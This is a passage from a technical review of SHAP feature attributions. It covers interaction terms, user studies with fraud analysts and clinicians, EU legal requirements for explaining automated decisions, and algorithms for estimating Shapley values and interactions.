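Leave-one-out fails when one code word can replace another, which is the "1 OR 1" failure again. The samples were small, with at most six cases per rule and model.

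SHAP found the code words but could not show whether the model needed just one of them (the "either" rule) or both (the "both" rule), because it gave them equal credit in each case. The sign of their interaction did show this, as it did for the two banks. Delaunay calculated interactions among the five top-ranked words to identify the pair and the rule. With probabilities, this worked in 88 per cent of tests of the "either" rule and all tests of the "both" rule. With log-odds, it worked in 98 per cent of "either" tests and 91 per cent of "both" tests.

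Delaunay then tested whether explanations help an observer predict decisions. Four other language models had to predict one decision model's answers to 55 notes without seeing the planted rule.

| Observer | No explanation | SHAP (log-odds) | SHAP plus interaction signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| Gemma4-8B | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| Nimble-9B | 75% | 80% | 96% |
| Tev1-4B | 80% | 82% | 80% |

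SHAP values alone helped the four observers little or not at all, which fits the theorem's implication that inferring behaviour from scores can be unreliable. Adding interaction signs helped two observers greatly and the other two hardly at all. This supports reporting interactions if the reader can use them, but the test covered only one decision model and simple rules.

### A system with known equations

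Higgs and colleagues could avoid removal tests because they studied a chaotic system with known equations. Their neural network takes the current values of three variables and forecasts their values a short time later. They used the equations to calculate the exact slopes, meaning how much each future value responds to a small change in each current value. From these slopes they built three reference explanations. The first consists of the slopes themselves, the second multiplies each slope by the variable's current value, and the third accumulates the slopes along a path from the average state. The third matches integrated gradients, and SHAP with the same baseline belongs to the same family.

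They compared seven methods with these references at 500 states of the system. Each family of methods agreed best with the reference built from its own formula. For the attribution methods, the signs of the scores matched their own family's reference 90 to 100 per cent of the time, but matched the other attribution family's reference only 65 to 76 per cent. The difference was larger for the sizes of the scores. With one exception, their correlation with their own family's reference was 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.19 to 0.33 for the other family's.

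This result supports using SHAP to explain differences from a baseline and counts against using it as a substitute for slopes. It can't establish an overall ranking of the methods, because each reference is correct only for its own family.

The references also describe the physical system, not the network, so a mismatch may be the network's error. This could explain why the explanations differed most where the network forecast best. Higgs and colleagues point out that errors grow slowly in the calm parts of the system, so a network can forecast well there even if it has learned the wrong slopes. An explanation that shows those wrong slopes would be faithful to the network even though it would not match the references.

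### When methods disagree

Different methods often give widely different explanations of the same prediction (Bordt et al.; Krishna et al., 2024; both cited in Günther et al.). A user who sees two conflicting explanations needs to know whether one is wrong or they answer different questions.

The study of the chaotic system shows that much of the disagreement between explanations can arise because they measure different things. A slope and a difference from a baseline can have opposite signs, as in model Q, where income scores +2 although a raise would lower the output. Changing only the baseline can also change an explanation. Higgs and colleagues describe a network that estimates the average global temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. The attributions spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics when researchers used 0°C as the baseline, but those for 2022 highlighted land and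 midlatitude oceans when the baseline was the average for 1850 to 1880.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. In the climate study, SHAP and integrated gradients gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline. But the impossibility theorem covers both methods, so we can't conclude from their agreement that either one predicts how the output will respond to a change.

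### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, and the model may be wrong about the person. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that popular explanations therefore don't give people enough grounds to overturn a decision.

They distinguish three kinds of error. A bank may refuse someone who would have repaid the loan, or someone whose true features justify approval under the bank's own risk threshold. The third and weakest finding is that the model makes an error on some input close to the applicant's. Popular explanations, combined with correct common-sense rules, can establish at most this third kind.

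Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, and LIME indicates that asking for a larger one would improve the applicant's chances. The applicant believes that larger loans are harder to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the applicant is right and LIME describes the model closely enough, some of the model's probabilities for similar applications must be wrong. But the refusal may still be right. For example, the true probability of repayment might fall from 0.32 to 0.28 as the loan grows, while the model's estimate rises from 0.28 to 0.32. If the bank requires a probability of 0.5, it is right to refuse all of these loans.

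They prove similar results for counterfactual explanations and for anchors, which are simple rules that nearly always produce the same decision close to the case, but they prove nothing about SHAP. In a footnote, they dismiss Albini and colleagues' counterfactual Shapley values because these depend heavily on predictions far from the case. The impossibility theorem supports that objection. An applicant with a score of +2 for income couldn't tell whether the bank used model P or model Q, so couldn't discover that Q penalises a raise.

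Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. The first is evidence that the bank used incorrect data and that the correct data would have changed the decision. The second is relevant facts that the model never considered, such as early drafts of an essay for a student accused of cheating. The third is disagreement among models that the bank had equal reason to choose. If 30 per cent of these models would approve an applicant and 70 per cent would refuse, one of the two groups is wrong, so a model chosen at random from them has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law may already entitle people to all three kinds.

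The paper's central argument is sound, because proving a decision wrong requires some fact about the person or the world that an explanation of the model doesn't contain. But the paper holds explanations to a stricter standard than its own alternative, which is to look at disagreement among models. When models split between two decisions, at least the smaller share of them must be wrong, but that lower bound can never exceed 50 per cent. Disagreement can therefore show that a decision was arbitrary, but not that it was more likely wrong than right.

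Explanations can also lead people to better evidence. If a bank gives three missed payments as its main reason for refusing an applicant who missed none, the applicant knows which record to correct. A full list of the bank's data would show the same error, but the applicant might overlook it among 80 entries. The paper also deliberately leaves out ethical objections. An explanation that reveals the use of a protected characteristic could be grounds for a challenge even if the prediction is accurate.

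Huang and Grote add that the information needed to contest a decision is often too complex for counterfactual explanations to convey. Like them, Freiesleben and colleagues would let people try a limited number of their own inputs on the model. An applicant could then enter the correct payment record and see whether the bank's model would have approved the loan. The applicant would still have to prove that the bank's record was wrong.

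## Do fuller explanations help people decide?

Many people who read explanations have their own decisions to make. For example, a fraud analyst decides whether to block a payment, and a doctor whether to order blood for an operation. An explanation could help them choose correctly more often, or it could only make them more confident in whatever they choose. Researchers can't distinguish these effects by asking people how much they like an explanation.

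### Eight versions of SHAP on one screen

Researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto measured both effects in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in absent features, with a control condition with no explanation. The 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases, about 100 each, from five datasets: one on card fraud, two on credit, one on incomes and one on health risks in pregnancy. The researchers trained two models on each dataset, a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees.

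Software for different versions of SHAP often uses different shortcuts, which makes the versions hard to compare. The researchers therefore used the same method for all eight, training a neural network for each version to produce the scores in a single step.

Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP scores, and short statements, for example that an age of 70 is high. They could also look up the case's data. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The layout was the same for every version, and participants didn't know which one they were seeing.

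The study reports its results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 60 per cent means odds of 1.5. An odds ratio is the factor by which a condition multiplies the odds, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. If people normally call 60 per cent of explanations clear, an odds ratio of 1.52 raises that share to 70 per cent, and an odds ratio of 0.57 lowers it to 46 per cent.

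The researchers estimated the ratios with mixed-effects models. These regressions allow for lasting differences between participants, since some people are more accurate or more confident than others whatever they see. The models also accounted for the dataset, the participant's experience and the difficulty of the case.

| Version | Source of values for absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
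|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal (standard SHAP) | Reference rows | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | A separate reference row for each feature | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | Reference rows similar on the known features | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
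| Counterfactual | Altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | Reference rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation. Those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

No version reliably improved accuracy, and the differences in that column are small enough to be due to chance. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or moderate harm. The reported standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 for standard SHAP and 0.8 to 1.7 for the joint-marginal version.

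The model's error had a much larger effect on accuracy, with an odds ratio of 0.19. Participants were far more likely to be wrong when the model's score was far from the truth. They may have relied on the model's score even when it was wrong, or the same cases may have been hard for both them and the model.

Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions, although accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Their results are consistent with that concern but don't prove it, because people can become more confident without following bad advice more often.

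Clearer explanations did not always make participants more confident. They found the filtered conditional version less clear than average, yet it raised their confidence more than the joint-marginal version, which they found clearest. Some explanations also slowed decisions, and with the zero baseline the median decision time rose by 16 per cent.

The researchers attribute the differences between versions to the definitions, not to errors in computing them, but their own checks give some reason for doubt. They compared each neural network's scores with those from a slower, more accurate calculation. For the zero baseline, the two agreed on the most important feature 90 per cent of the time. Agreement fell to 63 per cent for the conditional version and 53 per cent for the counterfactual one, the two that raised confidence most. Participants therefore often saw an explanation that ranked a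 different feature first than its definition would have.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, so the study is weak evidence about experts in particular. It took place under controlled conditions and couldn't show whether people learn to use explanations over months of work. The researchers also left out causal versions, which are too slow for systems that must respond in milliseconds.

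The study's design limits what its headline result implies for the dispute over what SHAP lacks. Every version gave one number per feature, and none included interaction terms. Participants couldn't see the scores add up to the prediction, because the chart showed only four features and every dataset had more. They also didn't know which version they were seeing, so they didn't know what the case was being compared with. The filtered conditional version resembles the advice to compare a refused applicant with approved ones. But that advice also requires telling the reader what the comparison is, so the version's low rating for clarity doesn't count against the advice.

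### Good scores on the metrics, poor ratings from people

Developers usually choose between explanation methods by computing metrics, which is cheaper than recruiting people. The same study tested whether this works, using the deletion and insertion tests, perturbation sensitivity, sparsity and contrastivity. Sparsity is how concentrated the attribution is in a few features. Contrastivity is how much the explanation changes when a case crosses from one decision to the other.

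| Version | Sparsity (rank) | Sensitivity (rank) | Contrastivity (rank) | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 3.97 | 4.10 | 4.40 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Mean baseline | 4.39 | 5.21 | 4.65 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Uniform | 5.25 | 2.81 | 6.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Marginal (standard SHAP) | 4.40 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Joint-marginal | 4.98 | 3.51 | 5.38 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 5.68 | 4.73 | 3.92 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
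| Counterfactual | 5.17 | 5.21 | 5.94 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Filtered conditional | 2.15 | 6.77 | 1.47 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

The ranks are averages over all dataset-model pairs, where 1 is best and 8 is worst. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores for insertion.

A developer who relied on these metrics would probably choose the filtered conditional version, which scores best on sparsity, contrastivity and insertion, or the zero baseline, which scores best on deletion. Participants found those two versions the least clear. They found the joint-marginal version the clearest, though it doesn't score best on any of the metrics.

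Eight versions are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers also analyzed individual cases. They tested whether each explanation's metrics predicted how clear participants found it and how confident they were, again adjusting for the difficulty of the case. No standard metric was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when explanations were sparser, contrary to the common assumption that people prefer a few strong reasons.

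The researchers conclude that metrics are useful for debugging a method but can't replace tests with people. People's ratings of clarity also can't replace tests of faithfulness, because a clear explanation may be unfaithful.

### Clinicians who followed the advice more

Explanations changed what participants did in a study of doctors, which seems at first to contradict the fraud study. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery worked with a decision-support system. They saw its results alone, with SHAP, and with SHAP plus a clinical explanation. Each format came with six written cases, and the order varied between participants. The doctors made a decision before seeing the system's output and again afterwards.

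Weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves from an initial decision toward the system's recommendation. It is 0 if the doctor ignores the system and 1 if the doctor adopts its recommendation. If a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends four, and the doctor settles on three, the weight of advice is 0.5.

| Measure | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
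|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, senior faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability of the system, all doctors (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Senior faculty trusted the result without an explanation least and changed most. The differences were not statistically significant for fellows or for doctors in surgical departments, where SHAP alone raised the weight of advice only from 0.48 to 0.50. In emergency departments, it rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP and to 0.83 with the clinical explanation.

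Doctors gave all three forms almost the same low rating when asked whether the system was unnecessarily complex, so the extra text didn't make it feel harder to use. This answers the objection that fuller explanations will overwhelm a busy reader, but only for explanations like this one, which put the result into medical terms rather than adding more scores to the SHAP chart. Doctors always saw the clinical text together with SHAP, so the study can't show whether the text would have worked as well by itself.

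The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows that people made better decisions. For example, a doctor who drops a correct plan for a wrong recommendation also gets a high weight of advice. This study shows that explanations can make people follow a system more, and the fraud study shows that they can make people more confident without making them more accurate, so the two don't conflict.

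Work on medical images has had similar results, though it didn't use SHAP on tabular data. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made sonographers more confident in reading ultrasound scans but didn't significantly improve their accuracy further. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good, among both primary care physicians and lay people.

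People who like an explanation are not always more likely to follow the advice. In the study of blood products, doctors who reported more trust and satisfaction also accepted more of the system's advice. But *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 study of sepsis treatment, found no correlation between how useful doctors considered the explanations and how closely they followed the suggestions. Doctors in training rated the explanations 2.2 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors rated them 2.0.

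### What readers find missing

When clinicians call an explanation incomplete, they may mean that it lacks something none of the four views of SHAP supplies. In the 2026 study *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers interviewed professionals who treat heart disease and showed them several kinds of explanation. SHAP was the favourite. Participants liked the quick overview that its coloured bars gave them, and many said that the top-ranked features matched their clinical experience.

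Participants made 12 positive comments and 8 negative ones about completeness. They asked for the normal range of each measurement and for a better view of how values had changed over time. One said adding normal ranges would make the chart complete. A few reference lines on the chart would have met these requests, whereas a full list of interaction terms would not.

The clinicians' approval also calls for some caution. One said they did not know what a SHAP value was, and several found the axis labels unclear until someone explained them. Clinicians may like an explanation because it agrees with their experience, but a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong to an expert.

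SHAP's format also causes difficulties. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 review, reports that health professionals preferred whole-number percentages and found decimals, negative values and outputs that don't sum to 100 per cent confusing and potentially misleading. SHAP scores usually have all three properties, as those in Case B do. Interaction terms would add more numbers of the same kind.

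The corrected scores of Létoffé and colleagues would suit these readers better, because they are never negative and could be shown as percentages that sum to 100. But a reader could easily mistake such a percentage for a share of the prediction, when it is a share of logical sufficiency.

### Replacing the features instead of the explanation

Another way to help readers is to build the model from features they already understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tried this with data on customers leaving a telephone company and on the physical signs of smoking. For each feature, they first collected about 30 ratings of how well people understood it.

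For each dataset they then trained two random forests with five features each. One used the five most informative features. The other used the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. In the smoking data, the second forest used age and weight instead of serum creatinine and GTP, two blood measurements.

The researchers turned SHAP values into sentences, without showing the numbers. A typical explanation listed the features that supported the prediction in order of importance, then any that counted against it. One gave a month-to-month contract as a reason to expect a customer to leave, and low total charges as a reason to expect the customer to stay.

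When 59 people rated single explanations on a scale from 10 to 50, the more understandable features scored only 1.03 points higher in the telephone data and 0.08 higher in the smoking data, and neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people compared explanations from both models and chose the one they understood better. They chose the more understandable features 185 out of 300 times for the telephone data and 200 out of 300 times for the smoking data. The odds ratios were 1.82 and 2.52, which correspond to probabilities of about 64 and 72 per cent.

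The two results may differ because of how the tests were designed. People notice small differences more easily side by side, and nobody had formally validated the rating scale. Both tests measured only what people felt they understood, and Rossberg and colleagues suggest measuring actual comprehension next. *Improving Explanations* (2026), an earlier version of the work, had judged the new explanations better at face value and left user tests for later.

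The two models in each pair were about equally accurate, so once the limit of five features was in place, choosing familiar ones barely reduced accuracy. The limit itself did reduce accuracy on the smoking data, where a random forest with all 24 features reached an average balanced accuracy of 83 per cent, compared with less than 76 per cent for either five-feature model. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for smokers and non-smokers.) The limit caused no such loss on the telephone data.

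Unlike every extension of SHAP, this approach changes the model rather than the explanation. It can't help someone an existing model has already refused. It is still relevant to how much detail to add to an explanation, because an interaction between GTP and creatinine will mean little to a reader who doesn't know what either one measures.

### Lawyers' opinions of SHAP

People can also use an explanation to challenge a decision, and the law sets a minimum standard for such explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They collected nine questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews about an imaginary bank that uses a random forest to decide on loans.

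The experts saw SHAP values and two kinds of contrastive explanation. One gave examples of similar applicants with the opposite outcome, and the other gave a rule for the decision and a rule for reversing it. In the questionnaire, the experts were asked to answer as the bank's legal adviser and to treat the explanations as meant for ordinary customers.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their judgements on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not name any one method that complied with the regulation. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would let customers exercise their rights.

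The study had nine hand-picked participants, so it can't show what lawyers in general think. It also assumed that the bank was giving honest explanations voluntarily. Still, the experts' two complaints are hard to address together, because adding interaction terms supplies information but makes an explanation harder to understand.

### What the EU's highest court requires

The leading case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed the customer as a poor credit risk. The information the company later gave the customer suggested very good credit. The company said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and cited trade secrets as a reason not to disclose more.

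In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must make clear which of their data the system used. Its main purpose is to let them state their view and contest the decision.

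The Court ruled that a company can't comply by providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its system however complex it is. If it claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The judges also said that, in a case like this one, a national court could accept an explanation that tells people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

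The judgment doesn't mention SHAP, and national courts will have to apply it to particular explanations. A short SHAP list meets some of the requirements. It is concise, and a list of all the features would identify the data that the model used. It is less certain whether a SHAP list explains the procedure actually applied, because a SHAP score depends on a comparison with reference data, which may have had no part in the decision.

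The list also omits the information that the judges suggested could be enough. In Case B, the applicant can't learn from the two scores that a guarantor would have reversed the refusal, or that losing the job would have changed nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that this weakness extends well beyond such small examples.

One plain sentence would work better: "You would have been approved with a guarantor, and you would still have been refused without your job." A company could produce this sentence from in-context effects or contrastive explanations, or by running the model again with changed data. The company could add it to a SHAP list or send it alone.

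A full Möbius decomposition would probably do worse than either, because a table that long is open to the same objection as the formula the judges considered insufficient. Under the law, then, how useful the information is to the applicant matters more than how much of it there is.

### Testing interaction terms and labels on people

The participants in these studies saw SHAP scores, clinical text, rules or examples. None saw interaction terms or labels such as "redundant" and "gated", so the results don't show whether such additions help people decide. User testing is uncommon in the field as a whole. State and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which only about a fifth of explanation methods had been evaluated with users.

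Delaunay's test with interaction signs comes closer to answering this question, but its observers were language models. A person with many cases to review may not read a table of signs as thoroughly as a language model does.

The two banks could be used in a simple experiment. Participants would learn that an applicant with a job and a guarantor had been approved, and then predict what each bank would do if the applicant lost the job. The correct answers are known, so the experimenter could score understanding directly instead of relying on ratings. Some participants would see only SHAP scores, others would also see the interaction or the label, and a final group would see a plain "what if" sentence about losing the guarantor. That sentence must not reveal the answer about the job, or the test would measure only reading comprehension.

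A test of whether fuller explanations improve decisions would also need to include cases where the model is wrong. If a fuller explanation makes people follow the model more often, and most of the model's advice is correct, their accuracy will rise even if they have become worse at noticing its mistakes. Reporting accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice would show whether this had happened.

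## Can fuller explanations be computed and reproduced?

A company can show a customer an interaction term only if it can calculate the term, and repeating the calculation should give nearly the same answer. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 coalitions, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. With 100 reference rows, one exact explanation takes about 105 million runs of the model. The pairs and triples then need no more model runs, because every interaction term combines the same values of v. Interactions are harder to estimate than SHAP values when the software can evaluate only a sample of coalitions.

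Explanations can be slow to compute even for small problems. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explaining 9,000 predictions of a ten-feature model took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, with 1,024 coalitions and 100 reference rows.

### KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values for any model in four steps:

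1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. Calculate v(S) for each one from the reference data.
3. Write each coalition as a row with a 1 for every known feature and a 0 for every absent one.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts v(S) as v(∅) plus one coefficient for each known feature.

This is Faith-Shap's weighted regression with only one term per feature, so the fit must again match v exactly for the empty and full coalitions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 proof that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression includes every coalition.

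In Case B, no pair of coefficients fits every coalition. The two coefficients must sum to −0.25, but the coalition with only x1 requires a coefficient of 0.25 for x1, and the coalition with only x2 requires −0.25 for x2. If the sample contains only the first coalition, the regression returns 0.25 and −0.5. If it contains only the second, the regression returns 0 and −0.25. With both, it averages the two solutions and returns the SHAP values, 0.125 and −0.375. All three explanations have the correct total, so a user can't detect sampling error by adding up the scores.

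### Why trees are easier

A decision tree sends each input down a path of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, which holds the output. TreeSHAP uses this structure to avoid listing coalitions. It compares one case with one reference row at each split. Where the two would go different ways, a hybrid of the two follows the case if the split's feature is known and the reference row if it is absent. Whether a hybrid reaches a given leaf therefore depends only on certain features being known and certain others being absent.

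Suppose a leaf with output c requires r known features and ℓ absent ones. Each of the r features switches the leaf on if it joins after the other r − 1 and before all ℓ. This happens in a share (r − 1)! × ℓ! / (r + ℓ)! of all orders, so the feature's score from this leaf is c times that share. Each of the ℓ features switches the leaf off if it joins after all r and before the other ℓ − 1, so its score is −c × r! × (ℓ − 1)! / (r + ℓ)!.

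In Case B, only the leaf for "job and guarantor" has an output of 1, and the applicant has a job but no guarantor.

| Reference row (job, guarantor) | What the leaf requires | Job | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no hybrid reaches it | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | no hybrid reaches it | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | job known, guarantor absent | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| (1, 1) | guarantor absent | 0 | −1 |
| Average | | 0.125 | −0.375 |

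The averages are the exact SHAP values. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves and reference rows, not with the number of coalitions. Neural networks have no leaves, so they need another method.

### Estimating interactions from a sample

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier estimators for interactions. One of them, SHAP-IQ (2023), uses every sampled coalition to estimate every interaction. For each sampled coalition T, it multiplies v(T) by T's signed weight in the interaction's formula and divides by the probability of drawing T. It then averages the results. The method is fast, but its estimates are noisy.

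KernelSHAP-IQ (2024) adds interactions to KernelSHAP's regression. It is accurate with enough data, but the regression needs enough coalitions to fit a coefficient for each pair of features, and a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs.

ProxySPEX (2025) trains boosted trees to predict v(S) from the coalition S of known features, then rewrites the trees as a sum of Fourier terms. Each term belongs to a set of features, and its sign depends on whether the coalition contains an even or odd number of them. ProxySPEX keeps the fewest terms whose squared coefficients make up 95 per cent of the total. A tree six levels deep can produce on the order of 4,096 terms, and each further level quadruples that number. The results describe the trees, which may differ from v.

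Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP, from May 2026, also fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions, then computes the interactions directly from the leaves. Each leaf again requires some features to be known and others to be absent, so a formula like TreeSHAP's gives the leaf's exact contribution to any interaction. Features that never appear together on a path have no interaction in that tree. Computing interactions from the leaves was usually 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than converting through Fourier terms.

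The last step corrects for the trees' prediction errors. ProxySHAP subtracts the trees' predictions from the true values of v, applies SHAP-IQ's estimator to the differences, and adds the result to the interactions computed from the leaves. This works because the interactions for a sum of two functions can be found by adding the interactions for each function.

Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 datasets of tables, text, images and molecules, with up to 1,776 features. They explained 30 predictions from each dataset and measured the squared error relative to the squared size of the true interactions. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. The main exception was for pairwise interactions in models with about 30 features, where KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes had the lowest error if it had enough samples.

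The test may favour ProxySHAP, because for every table with more than 25 features, the model being explained also consisted of boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and point to ProxySHAP's good results on other kinds of model. But they had exact answers for trained models of those other kinds only up to 35 inputs, the size of a network that classifies molecules.

### Why larger interactions are noisier

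The correction can make the estimates worse. Suppose a model has 30 features, and the software picks a coalition size at random and then a random coalition of that size. The coalition containing only a given pair is one of the most informative for estimating that pair's interaction. Its weight in the formula is 1/29, but its chance of being drawn is 1 in 13,485, so the estimator must multiply its value by 465 to compensate for how rarely it is drawn. The corresponding factor is 31 for a single feature and 4,495 for a triple.

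Thies and colleagues prove more generally that, for Shapley interactions among k of n features (k ≥ 2), the estimator's variance can grow in proportion to n^(k − 1) divided by the number of sampled coalitions. With 100 features, going from pairs to triples can multiply the variance by about 100. The proof assumes that the correction uses fresh coalitions, but ProxySHAP reuses the ones used to train its trees, which worked better in practice.

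Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of coalitions is far larger than n^(k − 1). In their tests, the correction could still help with pairs at 90 features if the sample was large, but with triples it did harm above 30 features even with a large sample. Leaving the correction out avoids this noise but introduces bias, because the interactions are then those of the stand-in trees.

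### Language models with many inputs

ProxySPEX was built for large language models, and Thies and colleagues describe it as scaling to thousands of features. Such explanations are hard to check because the exact answer would require running the model on every coalition of words. Thies and colleagues ran their own language tests on DistilBERT, a small model that judged film reviews. Fumagalli and colleagues used the same model on excerpts of 14 tokens (words or parts of words), each of which has only 16,384 coalitions.

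The closest thing to a test on longer prompts used the image-caption model CLIP, with about 60 to 72 inputs per example, counting image patches and tokens. Thies and colleagues had no exact values to compare against, so they used insertion and deletion tests. With 1,000 to 100,000 model calls, ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX and CLIP's earlier method. The correction took about ten times as long and didn't help. Software can therefore produce interactions for long prompts, but these tests don't show how accurate those interactions are.

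### Faster estimates of ordinary SHAP values

SHAP values have an advantage that pairwise interactions lack. Take any order of the features and reverse it. If the features in S come before feature i in the first order, all the others come before it in the second. Adding i's two steps gives

[ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(everything else) ] − [ v(S) − v(everything else) ]

where "everything else" means all the features outside the coalition just named. SHAP values therefore depend only on differences between a coalition and its complement, which Fumagalli and colleagues call the odd part of v. In Case B these differences are 0.5 for x1 against x2, and −0.25 for both features against none. Half their sum is 0.125, the score of x1.

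This explains why estimators improve when they sample each coalition together with its complement. In Case B, one such pair is enough for KernelSHAP to return the exact scores. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP goes further by fitting boosted trees to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features, then running a regression with only those interactions and the single features.

The table compares its mean squared error with those of LeverageSHAP (an improved version of KernelSHAP) and RegressionMSR (the method that ProxySHAP extends to interactions). Each method used about 100 coalitions per feature.

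| Task | Features | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 14 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Cancer | 30 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| Health survey | 79 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Crime | 101 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tasks. On the cancer data, a method that assumes no interactions among five or more features was more accurate than OddSHAP, but its error on the film reviews was about 35 times as large as OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that such large interactions matter little in tree models but remain active in deep networks. An explanation that lists only interactions among two or three features may therefore leave out more of a neural network's behavior than of a tree model's.

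The same shortcut doesn't help with pairs, because OddSHAP saves effort by ignoring the sum of v for a coalition and its complement, and pairwise explanations depend on those sums. The joint term in Case B is v(both) + v(neither) − v(x1) − v(x2), which is one such sum minus another. Reversing the orders shows that a pair's Shapley interaction index also depends only on these sums, for any number of features.

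### Guaranteed bounds for neural networks

An estimated SHAP value doesn't come with proof of how close it is to the exact value. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates lower and upper limits that are certain to contain a feature's exact SHAP value for a neural network.

Their algorithm works with groups of coalitions, each of which includes certain features, excludes certain others and leaves the rest undecided. It lets every undecided feature vary between absent and known, and tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer to get limits on v for the whole group. If the limits are too far apart, the algorithm splits the group by deciding one more feature. It can stop splitting once the limits meet, which happens early where the network behaves like a linear function.

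On ten test cases per dataset with 100 reference rows, the standard method of listing every coalition ran out of memory above 20 features. The table gives Verified SHAP's median times on three larger datasets. A dash means it ran out of memory or took more than 600 seconds.

| Dataset | Features | Within 10% of the output | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
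| Breast cancer | 30 | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 13 s | – | – |

An error margin of 10 per cent of the model's output can be too wide to rank features. If the output is 0.8, each score may be off by up to 0.08, which is larger than many of the scores. Verified SHAP also failed to find tight limits on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of features.

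Its most striking result was an exact explanation, computed in 34 seconds, of an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches. The patches form more than 10^19 coalitions, but v was the same for many of them, and the absent patches had a single baseline of zero instead of 100 reference rows.

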